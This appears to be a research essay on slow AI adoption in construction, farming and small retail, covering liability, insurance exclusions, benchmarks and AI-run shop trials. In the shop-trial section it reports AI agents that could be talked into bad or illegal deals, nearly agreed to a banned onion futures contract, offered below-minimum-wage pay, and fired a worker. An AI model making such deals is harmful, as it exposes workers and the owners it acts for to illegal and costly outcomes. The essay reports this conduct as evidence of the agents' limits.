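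The appeal court held that the state must release a bidder who proves that there was an error, that it materially affected the bid, that the public would lose only the chance of a cheap job if the bidder withdrew, and that enforcing the bid would be unconscionable. But it sent the case back to the lower court because the state disputed that there had been an error.

An AI miscount may be harder to classify than a misread digit. According to *Mistakes in Bids*, a chapter of an online textbook, a bidder can get relief for a clerical mistake but not for a mistake of judgement, such as expecting a pile-driving crew to work faster than it can. The bid papers must also show clearly what went wrong. If the program missed a whole floor, measuring the drawings again would easily prove it, so a court might well treat the mistake as clerical. The other side could argue that trusting the program without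 checking was a mistake of judgement. A contractor who hopes for relief should at least keep the program's count and act quickly. In a California case described in JLC's *How a Bidding Error Can Turn Into a Disaster*, the contractor learned of a subcontractor's huge mistake before the parties signed, had the right to amend its own bid, and chose not to.

The owner loses least. If the contractor withdraws, the owner pays the next bidder, whose price is probably closer to the real cost. The danger for the owner is that the contractor goes ahead at the wrong price and runs out of money halfway through.

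In *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), the Supreme Court of Washington enforced a licence that limited damages against a software maker to the licence fee, even though the customer said it had never seen the licence. Mortenson, a national contractor, had used Timberline's bidding software to price work on a Seattle hospital. On the day of the bid, the program displayed the same error message 19 times. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won, and found that it was about $1.95 million too low. Timberline had known of a bug for seven months and had sent a corrected version to some customers.

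British judges have more power to strike out such clauses in standard terms. In 1996 the Court of Appeal refused to let the computer company ICL rely on a £100,000 cap after its software overstated the population of St Albans and led the council to set its local tax too low. But a small builder would still need the money and the willingness to sue a software company.

So the smallest firm in the chain usually pays, but it would pay just as much if its own estimator had missed the top floor, because bidding law treats the two mistakes alike. Using a program raises or lowers a builder's expected liability depending on whether it makes more or fewer mistakes than the estimator. To find out which, the builder must be able to judge the program's output.

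### Insurance that stops at AI

Insurance treats AI differently. A builder's general liability policy pays when the firm's work injures someone or damages property. It would not cover the loss from pricing plasterboard too low, whether a person or a program counted the boards. But if a program left out half the steel ties that hold an outside wall to the frame, and the wall fell on a car, the builder would expect the insurer to pay.

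American insurers can now exclude generative AI from liability cover using clauses drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for them. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) for finished work removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big I, a trade body for insurance agents, dates the forms to January 2026.

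The clauses are optional, but insurers have moved quickly to get them approved. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a count by Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. By the end of July the firm had found 4,078 filings in 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force. Nearly all concerned the kinds of policy that contractors and small businesses usually buy. The filings show how many insurers may add the clause in a state, but not how many builders have it. No insurer under ordinary state regulation offered a policy to fill the gap.

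Using even a little AI may be enough to lose insurance cover. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, from an insurance broker, gives the example of an error in an AI-assisted drawing that contributes to a structural failure. The insurer might refuse to pay even if the builder's staff had reviewed and approved the drawing. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, from a construction law firm, suggests that the exclusion's wording may be broad enough to bar claims involving any kind of AI. That reading may be too broad, because a camera that tells weeds from corn does not obviously create content or responses. Courts will have to decide how far the clauses reach. Brokers and law firms have an interest in making them sound alarming.

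The insurance market has not settled on one approach to AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) cautions that many policies do not mention AI, which could leave claims in dispute. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, the head of the largest insurance broker, says he wants something more nuanced than a blanket exclusion.

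Insurance exclusions for AI can deter only the builders who know about them. A roofer who has not read his renewal papers will go on using a chatbot and discover the clause when he makes a claim. His gap in knowledge therefore increases his use of AI.

### Pipes and stucco

Past product failures have given builders reason to worry about who will pay when a product fails. From the late 1970s, American plumbers fitted millions of homes with polybutylene, a flexible plastic pipe that was cheaper and quicker to install than copper. Chlorine in tap water damaged the pipe and its plastic fittings from the inside, and after some years they could leak without warning. Homeowners sued, and makers of the raw plastic argued that poor installation was often to blame.

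U.S. Brass, which sold a leading brand of the pipework, filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and the companies that had supplied the plastic paid instead. In 1995 Shell and Hoechst Celanese agreed to a settlement that began at $950 million. DuPont, which had made plastic for the fittings, settled separately. Homeowners could claim under the main settlement until 2009, about thirty years after the first pipes were installed.

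House-builders habitually buy new products only from established companies. With polybutylene pipe, the suppliers' size meant that there was a company with money to sue, but it did not make the pipe any better.

American builders put synthetic stucco, a thin coating over foam boards, on many expensive houses in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1995 inspectors around Wilmington, North Carolina, found wet and rotting timber behind it in most of the houses they examined. Rain got in around windows and joints, and the cladding trapped it. Makers said that the coating was sound and that builders had failed to seal the openings. Several makers settled with homeowners, and Dryvit, one of the largest, accepted claims until 2004. Builders still faced claims of their own, and many of their insurers stopped covering the material.

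ISO also wrote a standard clause excluding synthetic stucco. By then insurers had seen years of claims about rotten walls, whereas they began to exclude generative AI before builders' AI mistakes had led to a comparable record of claims. Meanwhile, stucco makers brought out versions with a drainage layer behind the foam.

Builders can be liable for their work for many years, even when no well-known product failure is involved. In England, the owner of a home finished since June 2022 has 15 years to sue over work that makes it unfit to live in. If a builder follows an AI program's faulty damp-proofing detail this year, the owner could sue as late as 2041, when the program's maker may no longer exist.

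### What liability did to medical devices

Economists have measured the effect of liability on new technology most carefully in medicine. Its theory carries over to building, because a firm chooses between tools by weighing the benefit of each against the cost of being blamed. In Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, the value of a tool to a doctor is

benefit to the patient − risk of a bad outcome × cost to the doctor of a dispute

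If disputes cost less, the doctor becomes more willing to use a risky tool with large benefits and has less reason to use a safe tool whose main advantage is preventing lawsuits.

A builder faces the same choice in this invented example. He can count by hand, use a fast program that makes more mistakes, or count by hand and pay for a program that checks his count. The third column gives the yearly chance of a £20,000 mistake.

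| Method | Yearly saving or cost against counting by hand | Chance of the mistake | Result if he pays for all of it | Result if he pays a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | £0 | 4% | −£800 | −£200 |
| Fast program | +£800 | 9% | −£1,000 | +£350 |
| By hand, with a checking program | −£300 | 1% | −£500 | −£350 |

A buyer who bears the whole loss buys the checker. If someone else bears three quarters of it, he buys the fast program, and the checker becomes his worst choice. Liability therefore discourages buying the risky fast program and encourages buying the safer checker, so reducing liability would not necessarily increase the use of AI.

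Galasso and Luo tested the theory using patents from 1985 to 2005 and American state laws that capped what patients could recover for pain and suffering. After a state capped damages, patenting of medical instruments there fell by about 14 per cent, mostly after five years. The fall was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and close to zero in dentistry and optics. Patenting of non-medical measuring instruments did not change. On average, then, fear of lawsuits had created more demand for new devices than it had destroyed. However, patents measure invention rather than use, and many of the inventors were local doctors, whereas few roofers are inventors.

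Liability had the opposite effect in the market for implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) starts from the 1990 bankruptcy of Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants. Patients with Vitek implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. As in the polybutylene cases, the claims passed from a bankrupt maker to a supplier with the money to pay. In January 1993 DuPont wrote to customers that the costs of doing business with implant makers had become "unpredictable and excessive", and other suppliers also pulled out.

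Patenting of implants then fell by 36 per cent relative to other medical devices. That figure excludes jaw and breast implants, the two types at the centre of the lawsuits, so the decline extended to firms whose products had not failed. American firms' patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could buy from suppliers abroad. The suppliers' polymer patenting did not decline, because implants were a tiny part of their sales. Congress exempted material suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later.

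Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in AI, where a few large companies supply many small ones. Suppliers are most likely to withdraw when harm is hard to predict and their customers would go bankrupt before paying for it. Both conditions apply to a start-up that builds structural design software on a model from OpenAI or Google. The model's maker earns little from builders and could forbid such uses in its terms. Builders would then find that nobody sells the tool they need, but not know why.

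Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Companies facing mass lawsuits introduced about 40 per cent fewer new products of the disputed kind while the cases ran, typically for seven years, but their other products were unaffected. The companies then recovered, and the devices that followed caused fewer and less severe injuries. The return of synthetic stucco with a drainage layer fits that pattern.

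### Professional rules, European law and driverless tractors

The rules closest to building estimates come from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members include the quantity surveyors who price much of Britain's construction work. Its professional standard on the responsible use of AI took effect on 9 March 2026. Members must understand the limits of the AI they use, decide whether an output that matters to the job is reliable, and record why. They must also tell clients in writing, in advance, when they will use AI, and firms must keep a register of their AI systems. The standard does not bind a builder who prices his own jobs, but a court could use it to decide what reasonable care means for a surveyor. The standard also requires somebody to check the output, but Gallagher warns that checking may not preserve insurance cover.

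In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a careless provider or user of AI had caused harm. It abandoned the proposal in 2025, when it saw no prospect of agreement. The European Union did pass a new product liability directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. This directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and makers cannot use contract terms to avoid liability under it. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, lost data, or damage to property that they do not use solely for work. The directive could therefore help a family hurt by a badly designed balcony, but not a builder whose bid was $40,000 too low.

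Safety rules can keep driverless machines off farms before any question of liability arises. A Californian rule from the 1970s requires an operator at the controls of any self-propelled farm machine in motion. Monarch Tractor, which makes a driver-optional electric tractor, asked the state to relax the rule, but the state's safety standards board refused in 2022. A Californian grower who understood driverless tractors perfectly and had an insurer willing to cover one would still need an operator at the controls. Most other states have no such rule. In Europe, a new machinery regulation, due to apply from January 2027, sets safety requirements for self-driving machines, including a way for a person to supervise them from a distance.

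### Contractors who use AI without protection

Many contractors seem untroubled by all this. Jones Walker (2026), an American law firm, surveyed 125 construction firms. Contractor's *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls* (2026) reports that all of them were using, piloting or exploring AI, and that 97 per cent expected to use more. Only 47 per cent had a written policy on AI, and 7 per cent routinely put terms about it into their contracts, though 91 per cent said that AI had made them more exposed to cyberattack.

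Other surveys also find that rules lag behind the use of AI. A survey by the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, reported in Loria (2026), *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs*, puts construction behind other industries on policies for human oversight. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, polled 86 people in the building and property industries, most of them directors or senior executives. Sixty per cent of their organisations had some kind of AI policy, but only 20 per cent had one for the whole organisation. Contracts lag too. AWCI Construction Dimensions (2026) notes that the American Institute of Architects' standard forms contain nothing on liability for AI.

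Judging by these figures, liability seems to affect what firms use AI for more than whether they use it. If fear of blame kept contractors away from AI, those who went ahead would presumably have protected themselves first. But the Jones Walker sample cannot settle this, because it includes no firms that had decided against AI. A firm "exploring" AI may only have discussed it, and a law firm's contacts are not typical builders. The Census Bureau found that fewer than a tenth of American construction firms use AI, while a global survey of 1,000 building professionals by the software company Bluebeam found that 27 per cent did (reported in ASCE, 2025).

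An owner's anxiety about AI does not necessarily keep staff from using it. *Contractors worry about 'shadow AI' use by employees* (Thibault, 2026) reports that executives surveyed by Jones Walker worry about staff putting bids and schedules into AI tools the firm has not approved. An owner who fears blame may ban chatbots, or say on a survey that the firm doesn't use them, while the estimator keeps using one at home.

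Contractors' use of AI only partly fits the idea that liability holds it back. Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the software company ServiceTitan of more than 1,000 leaders of commercial specialist contractors. The most common uses of AI were cost estimating (24 per cent) and bid management (22 per cent). A wrong estimate can be expensive, so contractors are evidently willing to use AI where their own money is at stake. They can also check an estimate before they send it, whereas a mistake in a structural calculation may stay hidden inside a wall for years and then injure someone. If firms are slower to trust AI with structural calculations, liability would explain it, but so would a lack of good programs for the job.

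Researchers could test whether liability decides if contractors use AI by comparing states. Insurers filed their AI exclusions in different states at different times, and the Census Bureau regularly asks firms about AI. If liability is decisive, contractors' use of AI should have grown more slowly in the states where the exclusions arrived first. Researchers would also have to ask contractors whether they knew about the exclusions, which could not have deterred those who didn't.

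## Tests of AI on the work these industries do

Builders, growers and shopkeepers may not use AI because it can't do most of their work. Roofers, for example, spend the day on physical work that a chatbot can't do. In the office jobs most worth handing over, such as pricing a building from its drawings, a single mistake can wipe out years of savings. AI companies have let their models run real shops, and the shops have mostly lost money. If this explains the low uptake, firms use AI for letters because it writes them reliably, and they would learn little more from a course.

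### Desk work and physical work

Economists define a job's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. The best-known estimates date from 2023, when GPT-4 was new. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could halve the time it took without lowering quality. They found no exposed tasks in more than thirty occupations, including cement masons, stonemasons, roofers' helpers and operators of farm machinery.

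In the same year Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI could automate 25 per cent of the work across all American jobs and 46 per cent of the work done by office staff.

| Industry | Desk tasks | Physical tasks | Share of work AI could automate in the main hands-on jobs, 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Estimates, bids, schedules, safety records | Digging, lifting, laying, fitting | 6% (building trades and mining) |
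| Farming | Spray records, crop diagnosis, selling grain | Sowing, spraying, harvesting, milking | 28% (farm, fishing and forestry workers) |
| Small shops | Stock orders, prices, rotas, advertising | Serving, filling shelves, cleaning | 31% (sales staff) |

Both estimates rest on written job descriptions, and nobody tested AI on the tasks. The figure for farm workers looks far too high for people who pick fruit and drive tractors. The figure for the building trades, which make up about three in five jobs in the American construction industry, is easier to believe.

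Counting workers by occupation also hides some desk work. A self-employed plumber counts as a plumber, though he writes quotes and chases unpaid bills in the evening. Suppose he works 50 hours a week, 10 of them at a desk, and AI halves the desk time. He would save five hours, a tenth of his week, while a bookkeeper with the same tool might save 20 hours.

Physical work therefore explains why AI saves a builder less than it saves a bookkeeper, and why builders who use AI use it for few tasks. But every building firm has letters to write, so physical work does not explain why about nine in ten builders don't use AI at all. AI's limited abilities could explain the low adoption only if it were also bad at desk work.

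### Reading drawings

In January 2026, Kondratenko and colleagues published *AECV-Bench*, a test of how well AI models read building drawings. They wrote that people in the building industry had no good evidence on what AI could read. The models they tested read the words on drawings well, but most could not reliably count doors and windows, and often got only 39 to 55 per cent of the counts right.

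By November the best models could read drawings much better. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on drawings of real bridges and tunnels. Each question has six options, up to four of them correct, and a model scores only if it picks exactly the correct ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 56 tries. The wrong options are based on plausible mistakes, such as matching a printed length to the wrong steel bar.

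Two harder kinds of task require the model to produce a drawing. In one, it receives a print and has to recreate the designers' original file, and the researchers compare its version with the original. In the other, it receives an existing sheet and a change, such as widening a slab from 325 to 350 centimetres, and has to draw the new sheet. The table compares two OpenAI models, both from 2026.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
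|---|---|---|
| Questions about a single sheet, share right | 72% | 93% |
| Rebuilding one page, score out of 100 | 60 | 91 |
| Rebuilding a whole set of pages, score out of 100 | 37 | 88 |
| New values written correctly after a design change | 40% | 48% |

AI went from doubtful to good at reading within a year, but hardly improved at changing a design. In one task, an engineer had lengthened a bar in a bridge support from 3,430 to 5,042 millimetres. GPT-6 Astra corrected some of the bars that depended on it, but made one 7,902 millimetres long instead of 8,712 and left another unchanged, so every total was wrong. Across the design tasks, its new sheets scored six points lower on average than the old sheet would have scored with no changes.

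An estimator would still need to check the readings of a program that is 93 per cent accurate. If a price depended on 30 separate readings and the program had a 93 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would get all 30 right about one time in nine. At 99 per cent, it would get them all right about three times in four. The real odds are probably better, because the test questions are trickier than most of those an estimator needs answered. But GPT-6 Astra's lowest score, 87 per cent, was on questions about which objects to include in a count, and that is a large part of estimating.

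Better models can replace some of the skill that a course would provide. When rebuilding pages of drawings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 23 points lower on a page that was part of a set of 5 to 14 than on the same page alone. Models took only 1.2 to 2.5 times as many steps on a whole set as on a single page. A user who knew this would hand over one page at a time and get much better work from the same model. With GPT-6 Astra the loss is only about 3 points, so this technique is hardly worth teaching any more.

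These tests are easier than real building work in some ways. The models saw clean prints, while a small builder often works from a scan with pencil marks on it. The drawings also came from large public works, and nobody has shown that the scores carry over to kitchen extensions, whose drawings are simpler but often sloppier.

### Shop paperwork and sick plants

OpenAI's GDPval is the most quoted test of AI on other desk tasks. Experienced professionals supply tasks from their own jobs, and others in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its own GPT-5.4 had done so on 83 per cent.

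The retail jobs in GDPval include shop-floor supervisors and general managers, so a shop's paperwork is within reach of current models when someone supplies the facts. But OpenAI chose industries that each produce more than 5 per cent of American output, which left out construction and farming. Each task comes with the files needed to do it, but a shopkeeper who wants a rota has to tell the program who can open up and who can't work Saturdays.

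Diagnosing plants is harder to test, because research photographs differ from the ones growers take. In 2016 Sharada Mohanty, David Hughes and Marcel Salathé trained a program on about 54,000 photographs of leaves. It named the crop and disease correctly in 99 per cent of other photographs from the same collection, but in only 31 per cent of photographs from elsewhere. A more realistic test, MIRAGE, uses questions and photographs that Americans sent to extension experts. Vardhan Dongre and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4.1 correctly identified the plant, pest or disease in fewer than half of these cases.

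GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and the gains in reading drawings suggest that newer ones would do better. Some of the difficulty would remain, because a photograph of a yellow leaf often does not show the cause. An agronomist would dig up the plant and look at the roots, or ask what the grower sprayed last week. A grower who knows to supply this information gets a better diagnosis, so part of the measured failure comes from incomplete questions rather than from the model. Even better diagnosis may not raise yields much, since personal advice from human agronomists made almost no difference in the trial in India and Kenya.

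### AI in charge of a shop

AI companies have tested shopkeeping by giving a model money, a supplier list and authority to set prices. Anthropic and the San Francisco company Andon Labs began with a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Anthropic named the program Claudius and wrote in its first review, in June 2025, that "we would not hire Claudius". Later trials took place in a street shop, in a café and online.

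| Trial | Model | Money | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, San Francisco, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money | Discounts for anyone who asked; sales below cost |
| Office shops in three cities, late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Loss-making weeks largely disappeared | Staff could still talk it into bad or illegal deals |
| Andon Market, San Francisco, from April 2026 | Claude | $100,000 down to $60,000 by September | Stock that few people wanted |
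| Andon Café, Stockholm, from April 2026 | Gemini, then GPT-5.5 | 300,000 kronor down to 18,486 by June | Wrong orders, forgotten bookings, few customers |
| Fifteen online businesses, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | All fifteen lost money | Twelve sales between them |

The office shop improved most. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) credits newer models, better tools and stricter instructions. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to look up prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Anthropic counts these required checks among the most useful changes and compares them to ordinary office procedures. Because the changes were made together, the test doesn't show how much the newer models contributed. A second program acting as chief executive cut discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled refunds.

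Some weaknesses remained. Claudius was ready to agree in advance on a price for a large January delivery of onions, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. It also offered a member of staff $10 an hour to work as a security guard, well below California's minimum wage.

In the street shop and the café, people do the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a program, Luna, that handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. One clerk, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), said, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked staff to pick it up. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan,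 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written.

The Stockholm café's program, Mona, lacked knowledge that anyone standing in the room would have. In its first week it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and it later bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to an Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026). Andon Labs then switched Mona's model from Gemini to GPT-5.5. When a reporter visited for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the barista said Mona had become much stricter about checking stock. But most of the menu was unavailable, and Mona had scheduled a Sunday delivery for 5 a.m., when the door was locked.

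By November the café was still losing money. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days the AI fees matched or exceeded the takings, as Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. A model that works all day can cost a small shop more than it appears to, even if each question costs almost nothing.

The newest models have done no better at starting businesses from scratch. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a contest in which three of them each set up five companies, with $1,000 apiece and no human help. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* work out at an average loss per business of $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $256 for Gemini 4 Neon. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing, but it lost the least because it spent little on advertising.

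These trials are poor evidence about ordinary shopkeepers. None had a comparison shop with a human manager, and plenty of new cafés run by people lose money in their first months. Three days is too short to judge any business. Mona's losses also cover the month before the café opened, so they probably include the cost of fitting it out. The recurring problem in 2026 was a lack of customers, which better stock control would not have solved.

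A shopkeeper who wants help with Thursday's milk order would still make the decisions herself. She would strike 120 eggs off the list at once, because she knows the shop has no stove. The trials show that a program without such a person makes expensive mistakes. They give little evidence of how much it helps an owner who reads its suggestions before acting.

### Two tools at a fashion company

Getting practical know-how into an AI system depends on more than the software. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Devesh Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed the AI developers of a large New York fashion company from 2019 to 2023. The same developers built two tools, and only one succeeded.

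The successful tool helped decide how many of each product to send to about 180 shops. Ten people called allocators made those decisions, and they often overruled the forecasts on their screens. One said he knew when to do so from "a feeling you get after doing this for a while." The developers noticed that every allocator complained about bad forecasts, and replaced the old formula with a neural network trained on sales records, without ever writing that feeling down. The screen stayed the same, so the allocators had nothing new to learn and took up the new forecasts quickly. By the end of 2023, the company employed about half as many allocators.

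The other tool planned shop staff's hours. The developers wanted to talk to nine store managers but reached only five, who were busy and saw rotas as a minor part of their job. Finance staff wanted wages kept to a fixed share of sales, district managers wanted staff on hand when the shop was full, and store managers cared most about giving their best people a full 40 hours. One store manager had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week for which the existing model allowed 1,814. The developers sided with finance, a trial in twenty shops changed nothing, and the company scrapped the tool.

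Much of the allocators' tacit knowledge turned out to be a correction for poor forecasts, and a program could learn a better forecast from data. The rota failed because the company had not agreed what a good rota was, which a better model would not have settled. Narayanan and colleagues compared only two projects, and they inferred the reason for the cut in allocators, but the contrast is useful because the same developers used the same methods on both.

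A corner shop partly resembles both the successful case and the failed one. The owner alone decides what a good order looks like, so she has nobody to disagree with. But one shop has too few sales to train a good forecast, and the owner is as busy as any store manager. A till supplier with thousands of customers has enough data, and would probably do better to improve a number already on the owner's screen than to ask her to learn something new.

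### Sprayers, tractors and building robots

AI needs machines to do physical work, and the best-documented one is used on farms. Deere's See & Spray uses cameras along its boom to find weeds among corn, soybeans or cotton, and opens only the nozzles above them. Deere reported that farmers used it on more than a million acres in 2024 and more than five million in 2025, and that it cut use of the weedkiller it controls by nearly half on average in 2025.

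Those figures come from the maker, and five million acres is under 3 per cent of the land planted with the three crops. The machine saves little weedkiller in a very weedy field. It also can't spot-spray the chemicals that stop weeds sprouting, because those have to cover the whole field. Farm size matters here, as it did for automatic steering. If weedkiller cost $20 an acre, halving its use would save $30,000 on 3,000 acres and $2,000 on 200, before paying for the machine.

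A fivefold rise in a year is fast for farm machinery, and farmers needed little new knowledge because the cameras recognise the weeds. Deere was also fitting more sprayers, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from demand and how much from supply. Still, it looks more like a product reaching the market than a practice spreading slowly from farmer to farmer.

Driverless tractors do fewer jobs. Deere introduced one for tillage in 2022. The farmer takes it to the field, starts it from a phone and checks the pictures it sends when it stops for something it can't identify. Tillage is a sensible place to start because no crop is in the way. Other products have disappointed buyers. In 2025 an Idaho dealer, Burks Tractor, sued Monarch, the maker that had asked California to relax its rule on operators, alleging that the tractors it bought could not drive themselves as promised, so farmers who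 doubt such claims may be well informed.

Construction robots mostly do one step of one trade. SAM, a bricklaying machine from the American company Construction Robotics, sets bricks along a wall while a mason finishes the joints and builds the corners. TyBot ties steel bars together where they cross on bridge decks, after workers have laid them. Dusty Robotics makes a small machine that prints wall positions on a concrete floor. It needs a clean floor and an accurate digital model of the building. Many small builders have no such model, for the same reasons they haven't adopted BIM.

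Each machine suits long, flat, repetitive jobs. A house extension has short walls, and a mason would have made a good start on them before a crew had set up a bricklaying robot. Teaching small builders about these robots would not make them worth using on such jobs, but robots that could move between tasks and cope with mud, stairs and other people's tools might be.

In 2020 Walmart ended a contract for shelf-scanning robots, which were in about 500 of its stores, after finding simpler ways to get similar results.

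Site safety inspection falls between desk work and manual work. Khanna, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision Support in Construction through Industrial AI*, scanned a scaffold and showed it through special glasses to 19 people with links to construction in Sweden. Of the qualities the researchers asked about, safety scored highest and trust scored low. Ten of the participants were students, and the researchers did not test the tool's accuracy, so the results reflect only first impressions.

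### When a camera is cheaper than a worker

A machine that can do a task may still cost more than the person who does it now. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, compared the estimated cost of building and running a computer vision system accurate enough for each task with the wages firms paid for that task. Automation made financial sense for tasks that accounted for only 23 per cent of the wages American firms paid for vision tasks.

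Their example was a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a purpose-built system would cost to develop and maintain. They calculated that even if costs halved every year, it would take until 2026 for half of the vision tasks to become worth automating.

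Much of that cost came from collecting and labelling pictures and training a model for one task. General models have since removed a good part of it. The models that answered questions about bridge drawings were commercially available, and a baker can photograph a tray of flour bags and ask a chatbot whether one is missing. Businesses still have to pay for cameras, links to other equipment and somebody's time to check the result. For the baker, checking each tray by eye may be quicker than photographing it with a phone.

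The economics of AI have improved more where the picture already exists, as with drawings and photographs of leaves, than where the system must also act, as a sprayer does. *Beyond AI Exposure* also anticipated that suppliers could spread the cost of one system over many customers. This is still the most likely way for such tools to reach firms with three employees.

### Better models and the same builders

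Between 2023 and 2026, models got much better at desk work, but few builders started using them. In early 2024, 1.4 per cent of American construction firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Two years later the figure was still under 10 per cent, even though the question was broader. In Britain the figure was 13 per cent in mid-2026.

Models could already write letters and quotations and summarise tender documents adequately in 2023, and firms in other industries began using them for this work. A builder's letter is no harder to write than an accountant's, so something other than capability must be keeping builders from using AI for these tasks. They may not know it can do them, may not trust it, or may not care to save twenty minutes.

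For estimating, it is too early to test whether weak models were the obstacle. Models that read drawings well arrived late in 2026, and the latest figures on builders' use of AI come from June or earlier. Estimators who tried counting doors with a chatbot last winter and gave up were right to. Better models create a gap in their knowledge, because they would need to hear that chatbots have improved at this. If construction's use of AI climbs quickly during 2027 without any campaign to teach builders, weak models will have been a large part of what held back AI in estimating. If use stays near 13 per cent while estimating programs keep improving, it will be hard to keep blaming the software.

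A defender of the capability explanation can reply that 93 per cent is not reliable enough for someone who pays for the errors in the other 7 per cent. That is a fair objection for quantities, but it is weak for letters because the owner can read the whole result in a minute.

The comparison is of little use for judging physical work, which chatbots can't do and for which tools did not improve in the same way. If bricklaying robots had become cheap and versatile over these years and builders had ignored them, that would be evidence of ignorance or caution. Instead, builders have been offered a few specialised machines that suit large jobs, so we would expect low use whether the cause was builders' ignorance or caution or the machines' limits.

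## What slow uptake does to economic forecasts

Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth must estimate adoption, and most use one figure for the whole economy. Slow uptake by builders, farmers and small shops has little direct effect on their forecasts, because the three industries produce only about an eighth of American output and AI can do little of their work so far. Slow uptake would matter more if AI made the rest of the economy many times more productive.

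### The usual calculation

Most forecasts multiply three numbers:

gain in output = share of the economy exposed to AI × cost saving per task × share of firms adopting

If AI could help with 30 per cent of the work in an economy, cut the cost of that work by a fifth, and reach half of the firms, output would rise by 3 per cent. That is a one-off rise, spread over however many years adoption takes.

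The formula comes from Hulten's theorem, an older result in economics. For small improvements, an industry that makes up 5 per cent of the economy and cuts its costs by 1 per cent adds 0.05 per cent to total output. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) applied the theorem to tasks instead of industries. He took 20 per cent of the economy as exposed to AI, and assumed that AI would be worth using on 23 per cent of that within ten years and would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27 per cent. Labour accounts for 57 per cent of the tasks' cost. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of 0.7 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

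Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own figures into the same formula and got 0.68 points a year, almost ten times as much. They tripled the exposed share to 60 per cent, raised the share worth automating to 50 per cent (which multiplied the result by about 2.2) and raised the saving to 40 per cent (about 1.5).

| Forecast | Share of the economy exposed | How adoption enters | Result |
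|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | AI is worth using on 23% of exposed tasks | 0.07 points a year on total factor productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | AI is worth using on 50% of exposed tasks | 0.68 points a year (range 0.07 to 1.24) |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Varies by industry, from 10–30% in farming and construction to 50–80% in finance and software | 30% to about 60% of US firms by 2034 | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year on US labour productivity |
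| Arnon | 40% | 23% of exposed tasks, reached gradually | Total factor productivity 1.5% higher by 2035 |
| Jones and Tonetti | No fixed share | Machines take over a task once they are cheaper than people | Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075 |

The third row comes from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They count a firm as an adopter only if it uses AI regularly in its core business. They assume that adoption will follow an S-shaped curve, slowly like electricity, quickly like mobile phones, or at a pace in between like computers and the internet. The slow scenario also assumes less capable AI, so the range of results reflects more than the speed of adoption.

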